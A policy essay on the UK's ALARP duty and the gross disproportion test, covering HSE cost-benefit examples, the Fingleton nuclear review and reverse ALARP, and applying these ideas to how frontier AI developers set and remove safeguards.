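This argument assumes that the developer wants to take as much risk as the limit allows. If its model had a hazard of only 8, it would meet a limit of 10 with no safeguards, and a new safeguard would free no room that it didn't already have. Something else may also keep the risk below the limit. Koessler and colleagues expect an AI company to consider possible lawsuits and damage to its reputation alongside any risk threshold. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* notes that reputation, share price and customers often strongly influence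 decisions to buy safer technology, although HSE doesn't require companies to take them into account. If such concerns already keep a developer's risk at 4, the argument that it will use every unit up to 10 fails.

American paper mills stay well below their pollution limits. Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, studied 251 large pulp and paper mills in 28 states between 1990 and 2004. Each mill had a permit limiting how much organic waste, which uses up the oxygen in a river, and how many suspended solid particles it could discharge into the water. On average, the mills discharged less than 40% of the organic waste they were allowed and about 30% of the solids. About 1% of them broke a limit in a typical month.

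The mills also cut their pollution further when they saw a regulator punish another mill. In the year after a state fined one mill, discharges from the others in that state fell by about 7%. Shimshack and Ward found that most of this reduction came from mills that were already complying, including the cleanest quarter. The fines were rare and fairly small, with 39 in the whole sample, averaging about $32,700.

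The risk of breaking a limit by accident explained much of this. Mills clean their wastewater partly with microorganisms, often in outdoor basins, and the results vary with the weather and the condition of the microbes. About half of the violations for organic waste came from mills whose typical discharge was below half the limit. A mill that wants to avoid fines therefore needs a margin below the limit, and a bigger one when fines seem more likely. The two pollutants also come from the same process, so a mill that controls one carefully tends to reduce the other.

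This is good evidence that firms don't always pollute up to the limit, but weaker evidence that they keep the benefit of a new safeguard. Shimshack and Ward measured how mills responded to fines, not what they did when treatment improved, and they didn't try to explain why average discharges were so low. Suppose the limit is 10, and a firm keeps its risk at 4 so that it stays under the limit even when an accident doubles that risk. If a safeguard halves its risk to 2, the firm can expand until it is back at 4, with the same margin as before. If a safeguard made accidents rarer, the firm might even decide that 6 was safe enough. In both cases, the firm would offset the safeguard while keeping its usual risk below the limit.

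Carmakers are a clearer example of firms that used an improvement for something else. Knittel (2012), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, estimated that fuel economy in new American cars could have risen by nearly 60% between 1980 and 2006 if weight and engine power had stayed the same. It actually rose by about 15%, according to MIT News, while average weight rose by 26% and horsepower by 107%. Drivers got about a quarter of the possible gain as better mileage and the rest as bigger, faster cars. American fuel economy standards left carmakers free to make this trade, though they can't be the whole explanation, since buyers evidently wanted size and power. Knittel concluded that the tighter standards adopted in 2007 would force the industry to end this trend.

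Banks seem to do something similar with financial risk. In *Risk Management, Capital Structure and Lending at Banks*, Cebenoyan and Strahan compared banks that both buy and sell business loans, as a way of managing their exposure to bad debts, with banks that do not. The active managers held less capital, which absorbs a bank's losses, and had a larger share of their assets in risky business loans. In the terms of the small model, they had weakened another safeguard and increased the hazard. The comparison can't show that better risk management caused either difference, because banks that want to take more risk may also be more interested in managing it.

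A minimum standard can also lower safety when several companies contribute to one product. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. Both invest in safety because a safer product earns more. If a regulator sets a low safety standard for the second company alone, the first can spend less on safety because it knows the second will have to make up the difference. The product can end up less safe than it would have been with no standard. In the paper's simulations, a suitable standard for both companies prevented this, so the result is evidence against weak and badly placed thresholds more than against thresholds in general.

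None of these studies covered frontier AI developers, whose incentives differ from those of the paper mills. A mill measures its discharges every month against a government limit. It can be fined for exceeding the limit, and its staff can go to prison for lying about the figures. An AI developer usually sets its own threshold and judges for itself whether it has crossed it, so the risk of a fine gives it less reason to stay well below the threshold. The prospect of lawsuits and lost customers may partly make up for this, particularly for harms common enough to attract attention.

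That pressure is less reliable for an unlikely catastrophe, because a company can't lose more than it has, however much harm it does to others. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster costs both firms all their future profits, but they still race past the safety threshold when the risk of disaster is low enough.

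## When is a safety measure too expensive to be required?

HSE gives its inspectors the gross disproportion test as a ratio. A company may leave a safety measure out if:

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

With a factor of 10, a company would have to pay up to £10 million for a measure worth £1 million.

Even in the nuclear industry, companies usually rely on relevant good practice instead of this calculation, according to the UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*. HSE finds a calculation more useful when no established practice exists, when the practice is out of date, or when a site combines hazards that the standards treat separately. Frontier AI developers would often be in one of these situations.

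### The exploding chemical plant

To calculate the benefit of preventing an accident, the company lists the harms the accident would cause and gives each a value in money. It then multiplies the total by the accident's yearly frequency and by the number of years the plant will run:

benefit = frequency × lifetime × total value of the harms

HSE illustrates the method with a chemical plant with an estimated lifetime of 25 years. An explosion there would kill 20 people and injure 340, and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year.

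| Harm | People | Value of preventing one case | Benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | 360 | | £9,283 |

The line for permanent injuries, for instance, is 40 × £207,200 × 0.00001 × 25 = £2,072.

Eliminating the risk of an explosion is therefore worth about £9,300. HSE thinks the factor should reflect how severe such explosions are but is unlikely to be more than 10, so it might be reasonably practicable to spend up to about £93,000. A measure that only halved the frequency of explosions would justify half as much spending.

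This sum is small because the explosion is unlikely. On HSE's values, an explosion that killed 20 people would do about £37 million of harm, but the calculation multiplies that figure by the chance of the explosion happening during the plant's life, which is only about 1 in 4,000.

The frequency is also the easiest figure to get wrong. The same method would justify spending £930,000 if the true frequency were 1 in 10,000, but only £9,300 if the company's analysts persuaded themselves that it was 1 in a million. The company usually supplies the estimate, and a low one saves it money.

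HSE's main protection against this is sensitivity analysis, in which the company changes its assumptions to see whether the answer changes. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. Unless the company has already used the most cautious value, HSE is not convinced by a refusal if the ratio of cost to benefit exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that margin. Suppose a blast wall would remove the risk for £200,000, about 22 times the benefit. That is more than twice the disproportion factor of 10. But if explosions were three times as frequent as the company thought, the ratio would be only about 7, so the company would need better evidence before it could refuse.

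Sensitivity analysis deals with ordinary optimism in an estimate, but it helps much less if the estimate is wrong by a factor of 100, which is quite possible for an accident that has never happened. HSE therefore limits what a company can do with a cost-benefit analysis, however favourable the result. The company can't rely on the analysis alone to show that a risk is ALARP, and it can't use the analysis to justify an intolerable risk or evidently poor engineering. It also can't use the analysis to avoid relevant good practice, unless its alternative is unequivocally at least as effective.

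These limits work best in industries with a long record of good practice. An inspector of AI companies would have less established practice to compare with a developer's own estimate. Koessler and colleagues' doubts about AI risk estimates also apply here.

### Which costs and benefits count

A company can count the cost of installing, running and maintaining a measure, and of training its staff. It can also count the business it loses if it has to shut the plant down solely to fit the measure. HSE looks closely at claims of lost production, because some of that production is only delayed. If an oil company stops a platform for a month to install new equipment, the oil is still in the field afterwards. The company can claim interest on the delayed income and some extra operating costs, but not the value of the oil. If the measure looks too expensive because of the stoppage, the company should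 also show that it would still be too expensive if the work were done during planned maintenance.

The company counts only its own costs, but it must include the harm a measure would prevent to workers, the public and the wider community. Where relevant, it also includes avoided environmental damage, and it can add the avoided expense of evacuations and emergency services. The comparison therefore favours safety somewhat even before anyone applies a disproportion factor.

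Whether a developer can count other people's losses could matter a good deal for AI. A filter that wrongly blocks legitimate requests loses the developer some sales, but it also wastes users' time and denies them useful answers. Under HSE's approach, the developer could count the lost sales but not the users' losses when judging whether the filter is too expensive, whereas most economists would count both.

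HSE also distinguishes savings from safety benefits. If a measure saves an expected £1 million in rebuilding after accidents, the company normally subtracts £1 million from the measure's cost. But if the plant serves a safety purpose, such as treating hazardous waste, the company might have to count the £1 million as a benefit. If the company must spend up to 10 times the benefit, that £1 million would justify spending £10 million.

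Timing can also change the result, because HSE lets companies discount future costs and benefits, giving them less weight the later they arise. On its 2003 figures, a company should discount costs by at least 3.5% a year and health and safety benefits by no more than 1.5%. The rate for benefits is lower because HSE expects people to value safety more as their living standards rise.

Suppose a monitoring system that would prevent the explosion costs £4,000 a year for 25 years. The undiscounted cost is £100,000, or 10.8 times the benefit, so a company using a factor of 10 could refuse to install it. Discounting at HSE's rates reduces the cost to about £66,000 and the benefit to about £7,700, which lowers the ratio to 8.6, so the company has to install the system. HSE expects any company that faces significant future costs to check whether discounting changes the result before it refuses. If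 the company pays the whole cost of a measure at the start, discounting raises the ratio because it reduces only the benefit.

### The price of a death

HSE valued preventing a death at £1,336,800 in 2003, and it doubles the figure for deaths from cancer. Its values cover medical treatment, lost output and the human cost. HSE drew them from research on road accidents and on injuries and illness at work. It values preventing a permanently incapacitating illness at £193,100, slightly less than preventing an equally disabling injury, because it attributes a greater human cost to the suddenness of an injury.

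Some people object to putting any monetary value on a life, since it seems to let a company buy the right to kill. The usual reply is that a company that spends less than everything it has on safety has implicitly put a price on a life. If the price is public, a union or a neighbour can at least argue that it is too low. The figure also applies to small reductions in many people's risk, and HSE won't let a company use it to defend exposing one worker to an intolerable risk.

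A disproportion factor of 10 would raise the most a company must spend to prevent one expected death to about £13.4 million, or £26.7 million if the death were from cancer. When HSE last updated the page, in 2024, its table still showed the 2003 values. A company that used them today would undervalue its safety measures, because both prices and the value people place on safety have risen since 2003.

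These replies address the complaint about pricing lives better than a complaint about fairness. A company that leaves out a safety measure keeps the money, while its workers and neighbours bear the risk. One way to allow for this is to require the company to spend more than the measure is worth, but someone then has to decide how much more.

### How large is the disproportion factor?

In its best-known answer, HSE suggested to the Sizewell B inquiry that a company should spend up to three times the benefit of a measure that protects workers. For measures that protect the public, it suggested up to twice the benefit when the risk was low and ten times when it was high. HSE's nuclear inspectors adopted these figures as a starting point, and its inspectors of major hazard sites adopted similar ones. For proposed nuclear installations, Fingleton described a factor of 10 at the risk level that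 any new plant should at least meet, falling to 1 at the much lower level where inspectors normally stop pressing for further measures.

No court has set how many times greater than its benefit a safety measure's cost must be before the measure is no longer required. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says the courts have given no authoritative guidance even on what to consider when deciding whether a cost is grossly disproportionate. HSE has no formula either, and leaves its inspectors to judge each case.

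The choice of factor can decide whether a measure with a mid-range cost is required. At the chemical plant, a factor of 2 would justify spending up to about £18,600, a factor of 3 about £27,800 and a factor of 10 about £93,000. A £50,000 sprinkler system that removed the risk would therefore be compulsory at a factor of 10 but optional at 2 or 3, and a company that wrongly leaves it out may have committed a crime.

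HSE says the factor should rise with both the danger to each person and the number of people an accident could hurt. In the explosion example, the company would also have to justify using a factor below 10. Tying the factor to risk explains why some factors are higher than others, but not why the highest is 10 rather than 6 or 20. One can defend a margin as an allowance for bad estimates, or for the unfairness of letting one party save money at another's risk, but neither argument shows how large the margin should be.

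The factors are somewhat arbitrary, but a different factor would change the decision only for measures that cost more than they are worth, though not enormously more. On any of HSE's figures, a company must adopt a measure that costs half its benefit and can refuse one that costs a hundred times its benefit. A legislature could also choose a number, as it does for speed limits. But an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, which uses a factor of 1, gives no extra weight to safety, and several British lawyers think the law already requires something close to it.

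### Baker v Quantum Clothing

Mrs Baker worked in a knitting factory in Nottinghamshire between 1971 and 1989, in noise of 85 to 90 decibels, and lost some of her hearing. She sued for negligence and for breach of the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to keep workplaces safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". A 1972 government code of practice recommended a limit of 90 decibels. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected her claim by three to two. The majority judged the factory by the general knowledge and standards of its time, and held that the Act was no stricter than the law of negligence.

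Lord Mance, who gave the leading judgment, also criticised the gross disproportion test as "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. The statute required an employer only to show that he had done all that was reasonably practicable.

The older cases give some support to both sides. Fingleton quotes an early judgment in which the test was only whether the time, trouble and expense of a precaution were "disproportionate to the risk involved". Other judges, including Asquith in *Edwards*, said the disproportion had to be gross. Fingleton concludes that the case law is inconsistent and notes that people disagree about whether Lord Mance's comment is binding.

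The disagreement depends on how much of a judgment later courts must follow. In English law, they must follow the reasoning a higher court needed to reach its decision, but may depart from its other remarks. Lord Mance was in the majority, and his criticism fits the majority's view that the Factories Act added nothing to negligence law. But the employer won largely because it had kept to the accepted noise limit, so the court could arguably have decided the case without saying how far the cost of quieter machines or ear protection had to exceed the benefit. The claim also arose under an older Act than the one that now governs British workplaces, though the key phrase is the same in both.

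Nail (2025), a lawyer at Burges Salmon, treats the criticism as the view of the whole court. But the sentence quoted in Nail's *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* includes the words "in my view", which sound more like one judge's opinion. HSE has not changed its position. Its guidance to inspectors, updated in 2023, still derives the gross disproportion test from *Edwards* and doesn't mention *Baker*.

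Even if Lord Mance's comment is binding, it doesn't settle how much an employer must spend on a safety measure. A court could drop the word "gross" and still expect an employer to spend somewhat more than the measure is worth when lives are at risk. Or it could adopt something like Learned Hand's formula, which doesn't require an employer to spend more than the measure is worth.

### The proposal to drop "gross"

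The government took up the question because it wanted to build more nuclear power stations. In February 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce to speed up the approval of new reactor designs. John Fingleton, a former chief executive of the Office of Fair Trading, led it, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). In an interim report that August, the taskforce said many of the people it consulted wanted to re-evaluate how ALARP was applied, particularly the meaning of "reasonably practicable".

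The final report, the *Nuclear Regulatory Review*, followed in November 2025 with 47 recommendations. Fingleton wrote that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. He blamed government, regulators and the industry for a culture of avoiding risk at almost any cost.

Recommendation 8 would replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. Whoever applied it would consider the hazard, how likely it was, how many people it might harm and how badly, and the cost, time and difficulty of the measure. They would also consider official guidance and whether the measure might prevent "a desirable activity". Nail calls a test that Burges Salmon had proposed "substantively identical", and sees the recommendation as putting Lord Mance's criticism into effect.

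HSE's calculation already includes most of these considerations in some form. The main addition is whether a measure would prevent a desirable activity. HSE counts only the company's own costs, so it leaves out the clean electricity that the public loses when a reactor is never built. Under Recommendation 8, it could include that loss. The recommendation's wording resembles the Compensation Act 2006, which lets judges in negligence cases consider whether a precaution would stop people from doing something worthwhile.

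The recommendation would also reduce the weight given to safety, though nobody can say by how much. The owner of the chemical plant would have a better chance than now of successfully arguing that a £50,000 sprinkler system is out of proportion to a £9,300 benefit. But because the recommendation gives no number, the owner still wouldn't know in advance whether a cost of two or three times the benefit was proportionate. The recommendation would therefore do little about the complaint that the factors are arbitrary.

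#### Does the test cause the overspending?

Fingleton's examples show that the nuclear industry sometimes spends far too much on small risks. Expensive air filters added during the British assessment of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a Japanese design, cut emissions by the equivalent of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. In the same assessment, an inspector objected to the position of the spent fuel pool and suggested alternatives, one of which needed a 230-metre ramp structure. The regulator eventually accepted the original design, after the argument had taken a good deal of time and money.

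These examples show waste, but they are weak evidence against the gross disproportion test. Fingleton himself describes the alternatives to the fuel pool as "grossly disproportionate", which means the company could have refused them under the existing law. The filters would probably have failed the test as well. The problem in both cases seems to have been that nobody applied the test early or firmly enough.

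Other parts of the Review support this reading. Fingleton found that nuclear companies rarely calculate costs when making an ALARP decision and mostly rely on qualitative arguments. They often add a safeguard because they expect that to be less work than persuading the regulator it is unnecessary. Many face little competition, so they have weak incentives to cut costs. When the Atomic Weapons Establishment did argue for less demanding earthquake protection at a new facility, it saved about £94 million and nine months without any change in the law.

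ONR has acknowledged that industry and regulators have sometimes interpreted the duty in ways that led to disproportionate results. If interpretation is the main problem, more and better cost-benefit analysis might solve much of it. Fingleton wants this too, and reasonably argues that companies can't do the analysis properly while lawyers disagree about the gross disproportion test. But Parliament could settle that disagreement as easily by confirming the test as by abolishing it.

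Removing the word "gross" might also have little effect on new reactors, if the factor in use has already fallen to about 1 for the safest plants. It would have the most effect where the risk is high and the factor is closer to 10, which is where the case for extra caution is strongest.

Fingleton also argues that Britain is an outlier because other countries don't use gross disproportion. This may be true of nuclear regulators, but the main workplace safety laws of Australia and New Zealand require employers to consider whether a cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

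AI developers would not necessarily overspend in the same way. A nuclear operator with few competitors can absorb or pass on the cost of an unnecessary filter more easily than an AI company can absorb the cost of a safeguard that its rivals do without. The AI company has more reason to underestimate the risk, and a disproportion factor gives the public some protection when it does.

#### The government's response

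The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026) accepted that ALARP had stretched beyond what was proportionate. For Recommendation 8, it promised to consult industry and trade unions by the summer and complete any changes before the end of 2026, without reducing the protection of workers or the public.

However, the government did not clearly promise to abolish the test. It says in one place that the law does not define "grossly disproportionate" and that it will supply a definition, and in another that it will clarify "the legal definition of proportionality", taking account of the changes Fingleton suggested. A definition of gross disproportion might preserve a strong preference for safety, perhaps with an official range of factors, but a new test of proportionality might not. Minhinick (2026), in a commentary also titled *Building our nuclear nation*, observed that the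 government had accepted all 47 recommendations in principle but would not carry out every one exactly as proposed.

How to make the change is also not certain. Fingleton suggested regulations under section 50 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, while the government chose section 15. Ministers can't normally use regulations to rewrite an Act unless Parliament has given them the power to. In May 2026 the government announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill, and 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026) suggests that the Bill may need to provide that power or amend the 1974 Act directly.

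The 1974 Act covers nearly every employer, so a new definition might affect employers outside the nuclear industry. The barristers at 39 Essex Chambers expect Recommendation 8, if enacted, to have consequences "well beyond nuclear regulation", and Nail agrees. When the government explains the definition's purpose, it mentions only employers in the nuclear industry. A separate nuclear definition would limit the effects, but the same words in the Act would then mean different things at a nuclear power station and at a chemical plant.

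39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) is more sceptical. It accepts that the present system is complicated and slow, but warns that if the government treats caution as inefficiency, it changes the baseline from which regulators judge what is proportionate. *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, also from 39 Essex Chambers, predicts that regulators may come to accept risks that would now stop a licence application. Accepting those risks is hard to reconcile with the promise to maintain protection, unless regulators currently exaggerate them.

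The work has gone more slowly than the government planned. In September 2026, the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reports that some clarifications, including definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late. Related work on guidance has moved faster. ONR consulted over the summer on new principles for its inspectors, and the final version was expected in December, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026).

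Britain has changed its prime minister and chancellor since the March response, but the government still aims to finish the whole programme by the end of 2027, according to November's *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026). It does not appear to have made the regulations on gross disproportion yet, so a British company that wants to refuse a safety measure should still expect HSE or ONR to ask whether the cost is grossly disproportionate.

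## Can an existing safeguard be dropped once a better one arrives?

Companies sometimes want to remove an existing safeguard. A cost test applied mechanically would often let them, because each new safeguard leaves less risk for the older ones to prevent. British regulators let a company replace a safeguard with another that protects people at least as well, but they expect companies to start from relevant good practice. They also normally reject "reverse ALARP", the argument that a company may remove a safeguard because the money saved outweighs the added risk.

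### Why good practice comes before cost

ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for nuclear inspectors updated in October 2025, explains the phrase "relevant good practice" word by word. A practice can be a piece of equipment, a maintenance schedule, a training programme or a method of analysing risk. It counts as good if it is enough to make a risk ALARP. Best practice may go further, but the law doesn't require it and inspectors should not normally consider it. The practice must also be relevant to the circumstances, which is often the hardest part to judge.

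Regulators decide what counts as good practice when they assess a particular case, though a company can propose practices of its own and a court makes the final decision. ONR ranks sources of good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court. Approved codes of practice rank highest because a company prosecuted after ignoring one has to show that it complied with the law some other way. Regulators' published guidance comes next, followed by documents from standards bodies and industry groups, and then by well-established unwritten industry practices.

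Good practice comes before any cost calculation because someone has usually already weighed the cost against the reduction in risk. If most operators of similar plants have fitted a certain alarm, its cost is probably not grossly disproportionate, and a new operator can fit one without an expensive study. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles drawn up with nuclear regulators and companies, accepts that a practice from elsewhere may demonstrate ALARP if it is genuinely relevant. Starting with good practice also protects the public from risk estimates that happen to suit the operator.

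Safety measures spread from site to site. If a new power station installs a better alarm and its safety case shows that the alarm works, the designers of the next station will have to consider it. Once the alarm is common, an inspector will want to know why a station doesn't have it. Older stations come under pressure to add it too, because ONR also judges them against modern good practice. If the full modern measure isn't reasonably practicable in an old building, the operator should look for a partial one.

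ONR generally lets a company that builds several reactors of one type use the last one as a template for the next without reopening old ALARP arguments, provided the overall nuclear risk is low. The company must still account for what it has learned since and for differences between the sites.

### Reverse ALARP

Good practice doesn't require a company to keep a safeguard that few other companies have. For such safeguards, HSE relies on its rule that inspectors start from the present situation and let a company relax its controls only exceptionally, and only if the risk is still ALARP afterwards. ONR "does not usually accept lower protection standards" than current good practice achieves, though its guide doesn't use the term "reverse ALARP".

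Starting from the present matters partly because the company has already paid for the safeguard. At the chemical plant in HSE's example, removing the risk of an explosion for 25 years is worth about £9,300. Suppose a gas detection system that would remove this risk costs £100,000 to install and £1,000 a year to run. A company without the system would spend £125,000 over the 25 years, more than 13 times the benefit, so with a disproportion factor of 10 it could refuse. A company that already has the system would save only £25,000 by switching it off. That is less than three times the benefit, so the company has to keep it.

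Both answers would be the same for a plant near the end of its life. With five years left, the benefit of removing the risk falls to about £1,900. Installing and running a new system would cost more than 50 times that, but running an existing one would cost less than three times the benefit. ONR may accept a short remaining life as a reason not to make an improvement, if the closing date is irrevocably fixed and typically no more than ten years away. On these figures, a short remaining life would not justify switching off a system that already works.

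This reasoning is a weaker case for keeping a safeguard once it wears out, since the company would have to pay the £100,000 again to replace it. Good practice then matters more. If gas detectors have become standard in the meantime, the company should expect to buy another. If they haven't, it has a better argument for going without, though it would still have to persuade an inspector that the risk was ALARP.

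Regulators also accept temporarily higher risks when there is a good reason. Engineers may have to disconnect a safety system to maintain it, and dismantling an old reactor can mean breaking into its containment, which raises the risk now to remove a larger one later. ONR doesn't accept a short duration alone as justification. Its draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) warns inspectors to be cautious of operators who repeatedly extend the period because they haven't finished the work.

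A safeguard can create a risk, for instance by triggering when nothing is wrong, and ONR expects operators to take this into account. Removing such a safeguard may be safer than keeping it, and in that case the company doesn't need reverse ALARP to justify the removal.

### The case that the ratchet goes too far

Good practice tends to become stricter and rarely loosens. Fingleton argues that the latest plant design often sets the standard for the next, and that companies and regulators then treat the standard as mandatory. Demands therefore rise "with no clear link to an increase in risk", which adds to costs and discourages new technology.

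A higher standard can be justified even when the risk hasn't risen, though. If a safeguard becomes cheaper, ALARP requires more companies to use it. Fingleton's objection is stronger where a regulator applies a standard from another plant without checking that it is relevant.

That seems to have happened with the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. Its designer, Hitachi-GE, put the spent fuel pool on the operating deck, as is normal for boiling water reactors, and cited international experience. Some inspectors objected, citing a 30 cm lifting limit at Sizewell B that they regarded as relevant good practice. But Sizewell B is a pressurised water reactor with a fundamentally different design. The alternatives included dual lifting systems, major changes to the building, and the 230-metre ramp, which would in effect have meant redesigning the whole site. Fingleton adds that some of these alternatives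 would have increased the risk.

By ONR's own definition, the lifting limit may have been good practice at Sizewell B, but it was not obviously relevant to the new reactor. The inspectors therefore misapplied the rule. This only partly defends the rule, which probably needs to be clearer if specialists can misapply it at such expense.

Hitachi-GE added the air filters during the same assessment, to the exhausts from the radioactive waste building and the fuel handling area. Wide adoption of a measure is evidence that its cost is reasonable only if the companies that adopted it weighed the cost. If one company adds filters to avoid an argument with the regulator and the next treats them as good practice, an expensive measure can become standard without anyone having shown that it was worthwhile.

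Britain's nuclear inspectors similarly lowered their targets for radiation doses when they revised their principles in 2006, because average doses in the industry had fallen. ONR has acknowledged that the reductions were "not prompted by reviews of risk estimates", which had not changed significantly.

The change is partly defensible, because falling doses showed what the industry could achieve, and ALARP depends on what is achievable as well as on the size of the risk. But inspectors used the targets to decide when a further improvement was no longer worth pursuing. That decision should depend heavily on how much harm remains, and the estimates of harm had barely changed. Defenders of the targets reply that they only guided inspectors and did not bind companies. Fingleton answers that inspectors and companies both treated them as real targets. Their official name, "Basic Safety Objectives",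 probably encouraged this.

### Recommendation 7 and the new guidance

Fingleton's Recommendation 7 would make companies, not regulators, responsible for identifying good practice. They could draw on other hazardous industries, such as oil and gas or pharmaceuticals, and inspectors would challenge their choices in proportion to the risk. He also wanted ONR and the Environment Agency to review their numerical targets and revise their guidance by June 2026 to make clear that the guidance is not a list of requirements.

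ONR could reply that much of this was already its policy. A month before the Review appeared, ONR wrote in its guide that good practice "has no legal basis" and that companies could choose another approach if it made the risk ALARP. ONR's *Exploring Relevant Good Practice in the nuclear industry* (2025) presented good practice as an efficient way to comply. ONR attributes at least some of the trouble to misunderstanding. Its *Government regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026) announced a new policy team that would hold workshops on the subject for inspectors and companies.

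Some of the confusion comes from the UK government. Its *10th CNS UK national report*, written for an international convention on nuclear safety, states that licensees "must demonstrate that they are meeting relevant good practice". A company that read this would reasonably conclude that good practice was compulsory.

ONR published a separate policy on good practice on 30 September 2026. A news site reposted ONR's announcement with Wangmo's article on delays to the reforms. According to the announcement, the policy lets inspectors consider examples from outside the nuclear industry and emphasises that the law does not prescribe good practice. ONR said that this would not lower safety standards. The announcement describes how inspectors should use good practice but doesn't mention making companies responsible for identifying it, which was the boldest part of Recommendation 7.

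ONR (2026) went further in its July consultation on the new edition of the Safety Assessment Principles, due in December 2026. It proposed shorter, more general principles, without separate expectations for each kind of hazard, so that inspectors would be less likely to prescribe a particular solution by accident. It would also rename the Basic Safety Objectives "Regulatory Focus Levels" and raise several dose figures. The draft describes most principles as only "a source of potential good practice", and ONR tells inspectors to value the overall balance of safety above rigid compliance with each one.

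A company that departs substantially from the principles must still satisfy inspectors that its approach is equally safe, so the changes affect how it can meet the standard more than how high the standard is. ONR's chief inspector, Mike Finnerty, told ministers that it would remain "unwavering on safety" while it sped up its work, World Nuclear News reported. The changes would probably have helped with the fuel pool, because Hitachi-GE could have relied on boiling water reactors abroad and made the inspectors explain why Sizewell B was relevant. They would do less about the filters, since a cautious company might still find it easier to add equipment nobody has demanded than to argue.

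### What would count as good practice in frontier AI?

An AI regulator would have fewer established practices to draw on than ONR does. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to an approved code, but it leaves each company to propose what level of risk is acceptable. RAND's security levels are a more specific written standard, and Google DeepMind already uses them. Otherwise the regulator would rely mostly on practices the leading companies share. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all test new models for dangerous capabilities and add protections against misuse to the more dangerous ones. An inspector could reasonably ask the developer of a comparable model why it did less.

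Some safeguards are too new to count as good practice. OpenAI's rule on token-by-token monitoring, for instance, doesn't establish an industry practice. But a rival would still have to explain why it left this monitoring out, because ONR treats good practice as only a starting point when a risk is high or the circumstances are novel. A frontier model will often meet both conditions.

Companies would also argue about relevance, much as Hitachi-GE did. A developer that lets anyone download its model can't watch for misuse or close accounts, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers, so it could say that monitoring isn't relevant to its product. The regulator would then have to decide whether being unable to monitor excused the missing safeguard or was a reason not to release the model for download.

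A bigger difference from nuclear power is that AI safeguards go out of date more quickly. A filter that stops this year's jailbreaks may fail against next year's. If a regulator named a particular filter as good practice, companies might keep paying for it after it stopped being useful. The regulator would do better to specify a result, such as skilled outsiders being unable to find a universal jailbreak in a given number of hours. Anthropic's bounty for Claude Fable 5 was roughly a test of this kind. A company could then replace its old filter with anything that did at least as well, and the regulator could make the test harder as attackers improved.

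A regulator that rejects reverse ALARP too strictly could discourage developers from being cautious at the start. If every filter were treated as permanent, a developer in Anthropic's position with Fable 5 might not start with deliberately broad filters. The regulator could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance what evidence would justify a change. It should also accept that better knowledge can lower a standard as well as raise it. If testing shows that part of a filter blocks only harmless requests, removing that part adds no risk.

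Recommendation 7 would suit AI less well than nuclear power. A nuclear inspector can compare a company's choice of good practice with decades of experience in Britain and abroad. AI developers already set most of their own thresholds, and if they also identified good practice, a regulator would have little independent material to challenge them with.

### OpenAI's restrictions on ChatGPT

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would relax most of ChatGPT's mental health restrictions because it had new tools to protect users. The two rules could lead to different answers in this case.

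A requirement to follow good practice would probably not have prevented the change on its own. The restrictions were one company's precaution, and a regulator could hardly call them well established unless other developers had adopted something similar. If they did count as good practice, OpenAI would have had to show that its new tools protected users at least as well. Its main published evidence was the large fall in unsatisfactory responses, which measures how well the chatbot handles sensitive conversations when they occur. Restrictions can also prevent some of these conversations, so the fall doesn't show that the tools could replace the restrictions.

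The rule against reverse ALARP would have been harder to satisfy. An inspector would have assumed that the new tools and the old restrictions were both in place, then asked whether the risk would still be as low as reasonably practicable without the restrictions. OpenAI would have needed to show that keeping the restrictions alongside the tools was grossly disproportionate, or that the restrictions no longer prevented much harm. Showing that users were safer than before the tools existed would not have been enough. The inspector would also have asked about partial measures, such as keeping the restrictions only for users who showed signs of distress.

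OpenAI's best argument was that the restrictions made ChatGPT less useful to people who didn't need them. HSE would have counted that loss only to the extent that it cost OpenAI money, which seems too narrow when much of the harm from excessive caution falls on users. Under the proportionality test in Fingleton's Recommendation 8, OpenAI could also have argued that the restrictions prevented a desirable activity, and would have had a better chance of removing them.

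## At what level of risk does the duty stop?

The Health and Safety at Work Act sets no level of risk at which the duty stops. However small a risk already is, an employer must still take any further measure that is reasonably practicable. But inspectors don't normally press for improvements in the "broadly acceptable" region, where the chance of death is below one in a million a year, because they have limited time and can usually prevent more harm elsewhere.

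The duty continues below the level of risk at which inspectors stop intervening, though people often assume it ends there. A company in the broadly acceptable region probably won't hear from an inspector, but if it finds a cheap way to reduce the risk further, it has to use it. As Fingleton describes ONR's position, the company is "not given the option of stopping" where the inspectors stop.

HSE was more relaxed about chemical sites. Its withdrawn guidance let inspectors assume that a company in this region had nothing more to do if it followed relevant good practice. HSE acknowledged that this implied a disproportion factor of zero. Taken literally, that would let a company refuse a measure that cost £1 and brought £1,000 of benefit, which is hard to reconcile with the Act. HSE may have seen this problem, because it added that companies should at least consider obvious, cheap measures.

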